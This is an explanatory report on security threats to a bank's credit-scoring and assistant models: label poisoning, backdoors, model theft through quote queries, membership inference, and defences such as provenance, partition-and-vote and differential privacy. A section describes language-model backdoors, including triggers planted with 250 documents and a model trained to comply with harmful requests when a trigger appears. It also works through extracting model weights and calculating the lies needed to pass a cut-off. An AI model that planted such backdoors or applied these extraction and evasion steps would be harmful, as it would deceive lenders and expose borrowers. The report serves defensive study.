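
The addresses in the Lending Club file look invented. Lending Club's description of the data lists only the first three digits of each zip code, but the file has full addresses with all five. The zip code 05113 appears in both South Dakota and West Virginia within the first three rows. The number of columns in the finished table also implies that nearly 400,000 borrowers share just ten zip codes.

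A neural network in the exercise, which uses these zip codes, caught 6,830 of 15,572 defaulters (44%) and wrongly flagged 218 of 63,472 repayers (0.3%). If scores follow bell curves, a model with an AUC of 0.70 would catch only 2% or 3% of defaulters at that false-alarm rate. Real credit data almost never allow a model to catch so many defaulters with so few false alarms, but zip codes that contain only defaulters would.

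A rough calculation suggests that this doesn't fully explain the AUC of 0.90. If the zip code identifies 44% of defaulters and the model ranks the remaining pairs with an AUC of 0.70, the overall AUC is $0.44 + 0.56 \times 0.70$, or about 0.83. Reaching 0.90 would require something else, such as other zip codes that contain only repayers. Anyone with the file could check this quickly by calculating the default rate for each zip code.

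In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) removed the address from a Lending Club file of about the same size because addresses could introduce geographic bias. A real lender has even more reason to be careful with zip codes, which can stand in for race.

### The same experiment on Prosper loans

Niewzwaag and colleagues repeated their experiment on loans from Prosper, another US platform, which helps separate the two problems. The Prosper data include the borrower's state instead of the zip code. Clean AUC was 0.70 to 0.71, which is normal for this kind of data and supports the suspicion about zip codes.

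Salt-and-pepper noise lowered the transformer's AUC by 0.041 on Lending Club but by only 0.003 on Prosper. The noise can replace a borrower's zip code with another, so it probably hurt performance on Lending Club by corrupting the zip code column, which revealed the outcome.

The gradient attacks did far more harm on Prosper. The undefended neural network fell from 0.698 to 0.588 under FGSM and to 0.545 under DeepFool, which is close to guessing. On Lending Club, the same kind of network fell only from 0.901 to 0.873 under FGSM. A model can look robust because it relies on a giveaway that the attack doesn't change, but a real bank's model wouldn't have that giveaway. The Prosper results therefore better indicate how much these attacks might harm an undefended model, although each Prosper test had only about 3,900 loans, compared with 62,600 for Lending Club.

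The anomaly also appeared on Prosper, so the zip codes can't be its cause. The FGSM-trained neural network scored 0.705 on clean data and 0.811 under FGSM. The gap was much smaller in the other two models. The transformer scored 0.699 on clean data and 0.712 under attack, and logistic regression scored 0.695 and 0.701. These two differences are about as large as the variation between repetitions of the test.

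Clean performance again changed little on Prosper. The largest drop was 0.017, for a logistic regression trained on DeepFool, and the neural network's AUC rose slightly under FGSM training. Real adversarial training can reduce clean performance more. These models were trained on a fixed set of altered records, while the models at Feedzai that lost 4% to 7% had to withstand attacks aimed at each new version.

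### Other tests of the defence

*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, a December 2025 study by one independent researcher, does generate new attacks during training. It uses a small neural network to predict credit defaults. A PGD attack with half the limit used at Twente lowered the model's AUC from 0.735 to 0.658. After adversarial training, the AUC was 0.743 on clean data and 0.666 under attack.

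The AUC rose by 0.008 both with and without an attack, so the gap between the two stayed at 0.077. The new model seems slightly better in general and no harder to manipulate, although the summary describes it as recovering a substantial part of the performance lost to the attack.

The model's probabilities may have improved more than its ranking. Under attack, the average gap between predicted and actual default rates fell from about 8 percentage points to 3. That would matter to the bank, which uses the estimated probability to set interest rates.

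The study is weak evidence, however. It doesn't name the dataset, and one of its references has a placeholder where a document number should be. The summary mentions fraud detection, but the paper only outlines how the method would extend to fraud and gives no separate fraud results. The attack also pushes good borrowers towards refusal, which no applicant would want. This probably explains why the expected loss, which depends on estimated default probabilities, rises by 5% under attack, when applicants who made themselves look safer would lower it.

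Lenders can compare defences under a common attack using *TabularBench*, a public benchmark. Simonetto and Ghamizi (2024) tested more than 200 neural networks in five settings from finance, healthcare and security, with seven defences adapted from image recognition. They attacked the models with CAA, which did heavy damage to undefended loan models. Other researchers can submit their own models and defences.

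The benchmark is a better basis for choosing between neural networks than the Twente grid or the December 2025 study because its attack is strong and its coverage is broad. It doesn't cover tree ensembles, so lenders that use them would have to run their own tests. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), an earlier paper on CAA, sets out ten threat models with increasingly capable attackers. It finds that measured robustness depends on the attacker's budget and knowledge of the field, so a robustness score means little unless the budget is reported with it.

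Expectations should be modest in any case, given that MoEvA2 still beat a retrained loan model 85% of the time.

### Which threats adversarial training suits

Adversarial training is most useful against small, feasible changes of a kind the lender has foreseen. For example, an applicant might overstate her income by 8% and her time in her job by two years. Another might borrow from her brother to pay down her credit card for a week, which verification can't catch. The lender can describe both changes in advance, estimate their size and include them in $S$.

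Adversarial training makes most sense for inputs that the lender needs but can't verify cheaply. Where verification is practical, it is more effective because it removes the false value altogether and doesn't require the model to give less weight to information from honest applicants.

Adversarial training doesn't protect against well-forged documents. Someone who can produce a convincing payslip can put any income on it, and a scoring model can't distinguish a true income of $80,000 from a forged one. The lender could widen $S$ to include very large changes, but training would then push the weight on income towards zero, which amounts to dropping the input.

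Adversarial training offers little protection against poisoning, because it treats the labels in the training data as correct. The fraud ring's two hundred small loans were in fact repaid, so the model would learn from them as it does from any others. Adversarial training could help a little if the bank had treated the employer's name as something applicants can falsify, since the model would then rely on the name less.

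Adversarial training doesn't prevent model theft, because a thief only needs the model to answer queries and doesn't need it to make a mistake. An adversarially trained model still answers quote requests. A competitor who copies it through the bank's quote page will probably also get some of its robustness without paying for the training.

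## Data-quality checks against poisoned training data

If an attacker can influence a lender's records of past loans, the next scoring model may learn what the attacker wants, no matter how well adversarial training protects it against inflated incomes.

### How poison reaches a lender's data

The table shows four ways to corrupt the 40,000 loan records in the bank's next training run.

| Route | Who can use it | What is false |
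|---|---|---|
| False outcome labels | Staff or a debt collector with the right to update loans | The outcome: a default appears as "repaid", or the reverse |
| Accounts built up to look creditworthy | Any patient borrower | Little or nothing, perhaps one detail the bank never checks |
| A compromised data supplier | The supplier's staff, or someone who breaks into its systems | Bureau data such as balances and missed payments |
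| Retraining on the model's own approvals | Anyone who has already corrupted the current model | Nothing, but some records are missing |

Retraining can preserve an error because the bank learns how a loan turns out only if it makes the loan. If poisoned records lead the model to refuse plumbers, the bank gets no new repayment data on plumbers to correct the model, and the error can survive several rounds of retraining. An error in the attacker's favour does not last as long, because the attacker's large loans default and the next model learns from them, but by then the bank has lost the money.

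### Sabotage, chosen targets and backdoors

Some attackers want to make the model worse for everybody. The simplest method is to flip outcome labels at random, but the attacker has to flip many of them. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipping 20% of the labels on pictures of handwritten digits lowered a logistic regression's accuracy by 7 percentage points. At the bank, flipping 20% would mean changing the labels on 8,000 loans.

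However, accuracy can understate the damage. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, describes an attack on price-forecasting models in which flipping 10% of the labels increased losses by more than 130%. The survey also warns that attackers might reverse the labels that record whether certain kinds of past borrowers defaulted, so that a credit model approves risky loans or refuses good ones.

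Changing the decision for one chosen applicant can take far fewer records. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives examples, again with handwritten digits, in which relabelling one or two training images changes the prediction for a chosen image. An applicant close to the bank's cut-off is probably the easiest target. The model's overall accuracy would hardly change, so the bank wouldn't notice.

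*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) tested two models that read a table of labelled examples each time they make a prediction, instead of training on it beforehand. The task was to detect malicious network traffic. With 5% of labels corrupted, both models stayed above 99% accuracy, and with 20% corrupted, one of them fell to 88%. The researchers then planted a backdoor, which anyone who knows the trigger can use. They put an extreme value, the trigger, into 10 of the 2,000 examples and labelled those examples harmless. Malicious traffic with the same value then passed as harmless 96% of the time with one model and 99.7% with the other, while accuracy on other traffic barely changed.

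The fraud ring's two hundred loans are also 0.5% of the bank's records. The ring would probably be less successful, because it can't write false labels and its trigger, an employer's name, is a weaker signal than an extreme number. But Nassiri and colleagues also cite an earlier backdoor attack on tabular models that leaves every label correct. In their own tests, genuine, correctly labelled borderline cases did no systematic harm even when they made up a fifth of the table, so the trigger seems to matter more than the choice of records.

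Conventional scoring models have the same weakness. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) planted backdoors in four kinds of model, including XGBoost, a widely used tree ensemble. Their trigger can use any combination of numbers and categories, and its success rate was close to 100% in most cases. They assume the attacker has full access to the training data, so their results are more relevant to attacks by insiders and suppliers than to attacks by borrowers.

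Attackers can also poison a fraud-detection model through analysts' feedback. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) gives the example of a model that would send a suspicious transaction for review, with a score of 0.87, unless the transaction contains a trigger. The attacker can plant this backdoor by falsifying labels or the feedback on whether the model's decisions were correct.

Published poisoning tests on loan records seem to be scarce, so a lender has to extrapolate from these results or run its own.

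### Why quality checks miss plausible records

Banks already check the quality of their data, and these checks catch accidental errors well. A software fault leaves blank fields, negative incomes or two copies of the same loan, all of which break obvious rules. Such errors also tend to skew the model in different directions, so a few of them do little harm.

An attacker creates records that follow the data-quality rules and all push the model in the same direction. This is why Nassiri and colleagues gained a control over the models with 10 rows containing a trigger that they did not gain with far more flipped labels. It is also why percentages are a poor basis for a quality target. A bank that tolerates errors in 1% of its 40,000 records accepts 400 bad ones, twice the fraud ring's 200.

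OWASP's *Development-time threats*, another chapter of the AI Exchange, says that standard quality checks are not enough for AI because someone may have altered the data on purpose. A model's good fit to its training data doesn't show that the data is sound either. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that deep neural networks can fit completely random labels without error.

### Checking the records

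A provenance record shows where each batch of data came from and who has changed it since. The supplier can also sign the batch by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single digit, and signing that hash with a secret key. The bank recomputes the hash when the batch arrives and again before training, and compares it with the signed one to detect any tampering in transit or in storage.

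A signature doesn't show that the data are true. If an intruder changes the credit bureau's database before the bureau signs the file, the signature will still be valid. The ring's loans would also pass a provenance check, since they came from the bank's own lending system. NIST has yet to write up the provenance and integrity controls in its draft overlay. OWASP points out that an inventory of data and models doesn't block anything until somebody builds a check that reads it.

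Limiting who can write to the loan records applies the principle of least privilege. If only the system that processes repayments can record outcomes, a thief with an analyst's password can't mark defaulted loans as repaid. But someone has to be able to correct mistakes, and write permissions don't stop that person from entering false data or a supplier from sending it.

The bank can catch many false "repaid" labels by comparing each one with the payments that reached its accounts. This is probably the best control against false labels, because it doesn't depend on trusting the person who entered them. It won't flag loans that a fraud ring took out and repaid, because the "repaid" labels on those loans are accurate.

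Schema checks confirm that each record has the right fields in the right format, and range checks confirm that each value is possible. These checks catch crude poisoning. For example, Nassiri and colleagues used a trigger ten standard deviations above the average, which a sensible range check on incomes would reject. Tajalli and colleagues keep every altered value between the lowest and highest values already in the data, so their changes pass a range check. A false label also passes, because "repaid" is a permitted value even for a loan that defaulted.

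Outlier removal looks for records that are possible but unusual. It might catch the record of a borrower who missed six payments but is labeled "repaid". More elaborate versions examine how a trained model represents each record internally, because records with a trigger may form a separate cluster. One of these methods, spectral signatures, missed Tajalli and colleagues' backdoor in over 78% of cases, even in the settings least favorable to the attackers.

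The ring's loans look ordinary, so an outlier filter would do little better than chance. Removing the strangest 1% of the 40,000 records would remove 400 loans, about two of them from the ring. The next model would then be trained on fewer honest borrowers with unusual finances.

The bank can check new data using a trusted sample, such as 2,000 old loans whose outcomes and documents two employees have verified. It trains one model with the new batch and one without it, tests both on the sample, and rejects the batch if it makes the model worse. OWASP lists this method as Reject on Negative Impact. The method catches sabotage and a supplier's badly distorted file. It misses backdoors, because no loan in the trusted sample contains the trigger, and it will usually miss an attack on one applicant.

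The bank can also compare the repayment records of small groups with what the trusted sample predicts. If 10% of ordinary borrowers default, the chance that 200 of them all repay is $0.9^{200}$, or less than one in a billion, so a single employer with 200 loans and no defaults would merit investigation. The ring could respond by inventing ten employers with 20 loans each. Each employer would then have a 12% chance of a perfect record, which is unremarkable, but each name would also have less influence on the model.

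### Robust training and rollback

Robust training limits how much a small number of records can change the model. Suppose the bank estimates the default rate for each employer, and adjusts each estimate by adding 100 imaginary loans with the average default rate of 10%. The ring's employer, which has 200 real loans and no defaults, then has 10 defaults in 300 loans, a rate of 3.3%, so its staff look like excellent borrowers. If the bank adds 2,000 imaginary loans instead, the rate is 200 in 2,200, or 9.1%, and the backdoor is almost useless. But the bank also loses most of what it knew about genuine employers of that size. It could even drop the employer's name from the model, though an attacker with wider access could build a trigger from other inputs.

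Another method, TRIM, trains the model repeatedly, each time leaving out the records the model fits worst. This removes many false labels, because they contradict the general pattern. But it keeps the ring's loans, which the model fits easily, and it can drop honest borrowers who repaid despite looking likely to default.

The type of model also matters. In the label-flipping experiment with handwritten digits, a random forest lost at most 0.75 percentage points of accuracy, about a tenth of what the logistic regression lost. This is a reason to prefer random forests if the bank is worried about false labels, but it is not evidence that they resist backdoors.

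Robust training has a poor record against attackers who know about it. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) note in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* that data cleaning and adversarial training against poisoning have both failed under adaptive attacks. Tajalli and colleagues report that fine-pruning, which removes inessential parts of a neural network and then retrains it on clean data, failed in more than 75% of their results.

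Rollback means keeping dated copies of the data and the model, so that the bank can return to a version from before the attack. It works on every kind of poison, but it doesn't recover money already lent. The bank can use it only after somebody notices the poison and works out when it arrived, which can take years in lending. If the ring repays its small loans over 12 months and its large loans take another year to default, the bank may have retrained several times on the poisoned records. Provenance helps because the bank can delete the records from one source and keep the rest.

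### Partition and vote

The defences so far come without guarantees. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, offer one that has a proof. The bank would use it as follows:

1. Compute a number from each loan record with a fixed formula, and use that number to put the record into one of 51 groups.
2. Train a separate model on each group, without letting it see the others.
3. Let all 51 models vote on each application, and follow the majority.

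Suppose 40 models vote to refuse an application and 11 vote to approve it. An attacker who adds one record to the training data changes one group, and therefore at most one model and one vote. Every changed vote takes one from the majority and gives one to the minority. After 14 changed votes the result is 26 to 25 and the bank still refuses. A fifteenth could make it 25 to 26. In general, the number of added or deleted records that can't change the result is

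$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the winning and losing decisions, and $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the loser and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down. With 40 votes to 11, the answer is 14 for either value of $t$.

The proof holds whatever the 14 records contain, so it covers plausible records and backdoors as well as crude errors. The bank can also apply it to data that may already be poisoned. If the vote is 40–11 and the bank believes that at most 14 of its records are poisoned, it can conclude that clean data would have led to the same decision.

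An altered record counts as two changes because the alteration can move it from one group to another, so the 40–11 result holds against at most seven altered records. If the attacker can change only labels, the bank can ignore the label when it assigns records to groups, and the limit returns to 14.

Accuracy falls because each model trains on so little data. With 51 groups, each of the bank's models would learn from about 784 loans instead of 40,000. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where an ordinary neural network gets roughly 90% right. A vote of 50 models got 70% right, and a vote of 1,000 models got 45%. With 50 models, the guarantee for half of the test photographs covered only nine added or deleted training images.

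The loss in accuracy depends on how much data each model needs. On handwritten digits, a much easier task, 1,200 models still reached 96% accuracy, and the predictions for half the test images could withstand 448 changes to the training data. A logistic regression with a few dozen inputs may lose little accuracy when trained on 784 loans, while a large tree ensemble would probably lose more. The bank can measure the loss on its own clean data before adopting the method.

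Computing time is a smaller problem. Training 16 smaller image models took 2.9 hours in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023), compared with 5.3 hours for one large model, although predictions took up to eight times as long.

The size of the ring is a bigger difficulty for the bank. Fifty-one models can tolerate at most 25 added records, even when they all agree. To tolerate 200, the bank would need at least 401 models in complete agreement, each trained on about 100 loans, of which perhaps ten defaulted. Hardly any scoring model trained on so few loans would be useful.

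Grouping loans by employer would help the bank more. All two hundred of the ring's loans would then go to the same model and could change only one vote. The proof still holds, and the ring would need at least 15 invented employers to overturn a 40–11 decision. Grouping by date, a variant that Wang and Feizi describe, similarly limits an attacker who is active for only a few months.

The vote also gives only a decision, but the bank needs a probability to set interest rates. The bank could instead use the median of the 51 models' estimates. An attacker who controls 14 of the models can move the median no further than the 12th or 40th of the original estimates, ranked by size.

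Later work has tightened the guarantee. Levine and Feizi assume that one poisoned record is enough to change a model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate how many false labels each model can withstand. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, their method certified the median image against up to 26.5% more label flips with 10 models than the older assumption allowed with 1,000. Their exact calculation applies to extremely wide neural networks and to false labels only, so it wouldn't cover the ring.

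*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that the maximum number of poisoned records any method can withstand is roughly the size of the dataset divided by the number of clean records needed to learn the task. If that is right, partition and vote is already within a constant factor of the best possible result, and there may be little room for much better guarantees.

### Poisoned language models

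The bank's assistant learned from far more text than anyone could check. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the training data grows. Developers used to take some comfort from the size of their datasets because they assumed an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the data. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

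Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when their training data included 250 of these documents, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. The researchers taught a model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed the request. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

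These results don't show that 250 web pages are enough to take over a commercial assistant. The backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it survives the safety training that suppliers apply afterwards. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Still, if an attacker publishes 25,000 poisoned documents, a supplier that removes 99% of them is left with 250, which could be enough to create a backdoor.

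The bank can't inspect its supplier's training text, but it does control the old conversations on which it might tune the assistant. Customers write only their own side of these, whereas the attackers in the fine-tuning experiment also wrote the model's answers. An employee or contractor who edits the answers is therefore a greater risk than a customer. (Documents that the assistant looks up while answering never enter its training, but they can carry malicious text too.)

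Voting can also help language models. In one test in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), the attacker manipulated 10% of the examples that teach a model which answers people prefer. The attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.5% against a vote of 20 models. Running 20 models for every word of every answer would be expensive for a bank.

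OWASP also lists a cheaper remedy, adding clean data until it outnumbers the poison, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning* that this can backfire. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, the new model gave German answers to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the other prompts.

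The poisoned examples alone don't reveal whether the German goes with the name or with the task of writing numbers, since the two always appear together. Clean examples show the task without the German, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues capture this in a simple regression model, where the share of the hidden behaviour that the trigger brings out is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

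Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constant $a$ represents the model's resistance to linking the behaviour with the task, and $c$ represents its resistance to linking the behaviour with the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give an $L$ of 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean lists with $q = 1$ raises $L$ to 0.76.

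Clarke and colleagues also found this effect in a small image classifier, which they trained on 500 digits with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7". It misread 10% of other patched digits as sevens, and 60% after they added 9,000 clean digits to the training data. A scoring model might behave the same way, but they didn't test one. Their language models were small, and they created the poisoned examples themselves. With enough poisoned examples, one of the models learned the backdoor without any clean data.

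Even so, the finding undermines the common check of training a test model on a supplier's file alone. A file that passes this check may still create a backdoor when the bank mixes it with its own records. The bank should therefore test the model trained on the full mixture, although an ordinary test will miss a trigger that nobody thought to include.

Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify the source of the data, such as a supplier's template or tag, before mixing it with other data, but they haven't tested this. The bank would still need the tags to trace bad records, so it should keep them in its provenance log and out of the training text.

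## Access limits against model theft and data leakage

An attacker who can't change a lender's scoring model may still learn how it works, or whose loans it was trained on, from its answers to ordinary queries. The lender therefore has to limit who gets answers, how many they get and how much each one reveals.

### Copying a model with eleven quotes

Suppose the bank's scoring model is a logistic regression with ten inputs. It estimates the probability of default, $p$, from

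$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_{10}x_{10}$$

A competitor knows the inputs, because he types them in, but not the ten weights or the constant $\beta$. If the quote page returns the exact $p$, each quote gives him one linear equation in these eleven unknowns. Eleven quotes are enough to solve for them if none of the equations follows from the others.

The simplest method is to change one input at a time. Say a made-up applicant gets a $p$ of 0.20, a log-odds of −1.386. The same applicant with $10,000 more income gets 0.18, or −1.516. The weight on income is therefore −0.13 per $10,000. Nine more quotes give the other weights, and the first quote then gives $\beta$.

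Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, extracted logistic regressions with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Their copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested. The number of queries depends on the number of input features, not the amount of training data, so training a credit model on ten years of loans doesn't make it harder to copy.

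The competitor needs many more queries if the page only shows whether the bank would lend, because he has to adjust each input repeatedly until the answer flips. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as when they could see probabilities. At that ratio, the bank's model would take about 550 queries. The competitor would also find only the line between approval and refusal, not the probabilities behind the interest rates, because doubling every weight and adjusting $\beta$ to match can leave every decision unchanged.

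The bank's page shows an interest rate, which is closer to the first case. If the bank calculates the rate from $p$ with a fixed formula and doesn't round it much, the rate contains nearly the same information as $p$. A competitor who only wants to undercut the bank's prices doesn't need $p$.

Other kinds of model take more queries to copy. Tramèr and colleagues copied a decision tree trained on German loan data and hosted by BigML, a commercial prediction service, with 1,150 queries in under eleven minutes. They suspected that random forests would be harder to copy but didn't test any. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have since tested them in *CUTPURSE*. With 1,000 queries, their copy of a random forest agreed with the original on 91% of cases in a crop dataset and 73% in a dataset of handwritten digits.

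### Why a copy helps a dishonest applicant

An applicant who has the model's weights can calculate in advance how much she needs to lie. If her honest application scores 0.19 and the cut-off is 0.15, she has to lower her log-odds by 0.285. Each additional $10,000 of reported income lowers them by 0.13, so she would need to invent about $22,000. She can also work out which combination of smaller lies would have the same effect and attract less attention.

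A copied model doesn't have to be very accurate to help an attacker evade the original. Tramèr and colleagues cite work on neural networks in which a substitute that agreed with the original only about 80% of the time was enough to prepare evasions that usually worked. A control that reduces the copy's accuracy from 99% to 85% may therefore do more to protect the bank's prices than to prevent evasion.

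### Finding out who borrowed

In membership inference, the attacker already has a person's details and wants to know whether the bank once lent to that person. If the bank trains a separate model for debt-consolidation loans, a positive answer also reveals that the person had debts to consolidate.

The strongest standard attack, LiRA, compares two explanations for the model's answer. The attacker trains many models of his own on similar data, half of them with the target's record and half without. He then checks which group's answers look more like the bank's:

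$$\text{score} = \log\frac{p_{\text{in}}(s)}{p_{\text{out}}(s)}$$

Here $s$ measures how confidently the bank's model predicts the target's outcome, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ describe how often the attacker's two groups of models produce that value. A high score suggests that the record was in the training data.

Researchers usually report the share of training-set members that an attack identifies while wrongly flagging only a small share of non-members, often 1%. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) explains that this measure focuses on the people an attacker can identify with confidence and fits the "reasonably likely" standard in EU data protection law. An average across all borrowers would hide the risk from a model that completely exposes 1% of them.

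Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026), in *TabPATE*, attacked TabPFN, a model that reads a table of labelled records each time it makes a prediction. They used five small datasets, including the German loans. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attacks found these shares of the members on average:

| What the attacker can do | Members found |
|---|---|
| See decisions only | 1.4% |
| See probabilities | 9.9% |
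| See decisions and add records to the table | 29.7% |
| See probabilities and add records | 75.4% |

Suppose an employer tests 1,000 people, of whom 100 have borrowed from the bank. If he can see the model's probabilities, he finds about ten borrowers and wrongly flags nine other people, so only about half the people he flags are borrowers. If he can also add records to the training data, he finds 75 borrowers and still wrongly flags nine people. This is another reason to control who can write to the training data. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), the draft for predictive AI, recommends testing whether an attacker could add data that helps him extract more of the training set.

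These figures probably overstate the risk for a conventional scoring model, because TabPFN takes the private records as input when it makes a prediction. In *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, Preen and Smith (2025) ran LiRA against decision trees, random forests and XGBoost on six datasets, mostly medical. On one measure of how many members the attack found at a low false-positive rate, it did clearly better than chance in only 451 of about 73,600 combinations of model settings and data. One of the datasets had only 583 records, which makes such a result harder to reach there. The models did leak some information, because the attack almost always beat chance on a different measure, which compares its most and least confident guesses.

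Preen and Smith also found that excluding risky model settings can reduce the leak with little loss of accuracy. The risky models had deep trees, many trees or very few records at the end of each branch, and they were not noticeably more accurate on new data. In one case, excluding the risky random-forest settings lowered the best achievable AUC by 0.005 and the attack's AUC by 0.13. A lender can apply such limits before training. A logistic regression with eleven parameters, fitted to 40,000 loans, can memorise very little about any one borrower.

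### Matching controls to steps

| Control | Step it makes harder | What gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication and role-based access | Getting answers, or opening the model file | Genuine customers and authorised staff |
| Query limits per identity | Collecting enough answers | Many accounts, or an attack that needs few answers |
| Coarser outputs | Learning much from each answer | More queries |
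| Detection of probing | Sending a long series of test applications | Realistic applications, spread over time |
| Encryption of stored weights | Reading a stolen file | Queries, or access to the running system |
| Differential privacy | Linking an answer to one person's record | Model extraction, which it doesn't address |

Role-based access applies the principle of least privilege to each job. A loan officer needs the decision and the rate, an analyst needs the probabilities, and only the program that runs the model needs the weights. Google lists limits on internal access as a control against the theft of stored models, and access management in the application as a control against reverse engineering through queries. A bank needs both, because securing the stored file doesn't stop someone from reverse engineering the model through an unrestricted quote page.

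Query limits and coarser outputs work much better together than apart. Query limits are almost useless when answers are exact, since the eleven-quote attack takes only three days at five quotes a day. If the page gives only a yes or no, the attack needs 550 queries and takes 110 days under the same limit.

Rounding probabilities is a compromise, and slight rounding does not stop every attack. When Tramèr and colleagues rounded to four or five decimal places, their equation-solving attack worked as well as before. Rounding to two or three places weakened it, but it still did far better than an attack that saw only decisions. In the income example, rounding to two places could put the estimated weight off by as much as half, but the competitor can add $100,000 instead of $10,000, which cuts the possible error to about a tenth. Rounding protects decision trees better because the attack on them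 uses the exact confidence value to tell one branch from another. Rounding to three or four places severely weakened that attack for most of the trees.

Coarser outputs also help against membership inference. In the TabPFN tests, an attacker who saw only decisions found 1.4% of members, hardly more than the 1% expected from guessing. Hiding the rate entirely would hurt honest customers who are comparing loans, but they don't need it to three decimal places. The bank could show a range on the anonymous page and give the exact rate only after checking the applicant's identity.

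Detectors look for patterns such as dozens of applications that are identical except for one field, but honest customers also produce this pattern when they try different loan amounts. The competitor can avoid it, because almost any eleven varied applications will do, and he can choose all of them before he sends the first. A detector has a reasonable chance of catching an attack that takes 550 queries, but hardly any chance of catching one that takes eleven.

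### Where access control fails

An attacker with 50 accounts can finish the 110-day attack in less than three days. Requiring a verified identity for each account makes using many accounts expensive, but also puts off honest people who only want a rough quote.

Insiders are a different problem because their access is legitimate. An analyst who tests the scoring model may run it a million times a day, and encryption doesn't protect the weights from her because the system decrypts them for her. The bank can block model exports that lack a second person's approval, and it can log bulk queries. If the model is a small logistic regression with eleven parameters, neither measure stops someone from memorising or photographing them, so the bank should probably assume that some former employees know roughly how the model works.

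Access control helps least when the attacker's only query is a real application, such as when an applicant inflates her income. Membership inference can also work with a single query. A former spouse who knows the target's old finances can enter them into the quote page once, and no sensible limit would prevent that. He needs to know them accurately, though, and the high error rates above still apply.

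Applicants can also reveal how a model decides by pooling the details and outcomes of their real applications, for example on a web forum. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, show how much anyone can infer from such a collection without solving for the weights. If a linear model approves two applicants, it approves everybody whose figures lie on the line between theirs. Refusals also allow inferences about other applicants. Suppose the bank refuses someone with a card utilisation of 60% and an income of $40,000, but approves an otherwise identical applicant with 50% and $50,000. The model must then also approve an otherwise identical applicant with 40% and $60,000, because the same change improves the score again. The bank's query limits don't prevent this, because each post comes from a genuine customer who applied only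 once.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect the finished model. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $O$ of possible results,

$$P[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

The probabilities come from random noise that the procedure adds. A small $\varepsilon$ means the bank would have been nearly as likely to produce the same model if a given borrower had never applied. $\delta$ allows for a tiny chance of failure, such as 0.00001.

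Differential privacy limits the share of members that a membership inference attack can find to $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the attack's false-positive rate, plus $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a false-positive rate of 1%, the limit is about 2.7% plus $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 10$, the limit is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing at that false-positive rate. A bank therefore needs to know $\varepsilon$ to judge a supplier's claim that a model is differentially private.

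The usual way to train such a model is noisy gradient training, or DP-SGD:

1. Take a random batch of loans and calculate, for each loan separately, how it would change the model's weights.
2. Shrink any change that is larger than a fixed limit, so that no borrower can pull harder than that.
3. Add up the changes and add random noise in proportion to the limit.
4. Update the weights and repeat, keeping count of the total $\varepsilon$, which grows with every step.

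The noise makes the model less accurate. In the tests by Wahdany and colleagues, TabPFN had a balanced accuracy of 76.7% without privacy, where guessing scores 50%. A neural network trained with DP-SGD reached only 52.3% even at $\varepsilon = 10$. This is an average over five datasets. Only one of them, the German loans, concerns credit, and none had more than about 5,400 records. The bank would probably lose much less accuracy with 40,000 loans, because the borrowers' combined effect on training grows with their number, while the noise needed to hide one of them does not.

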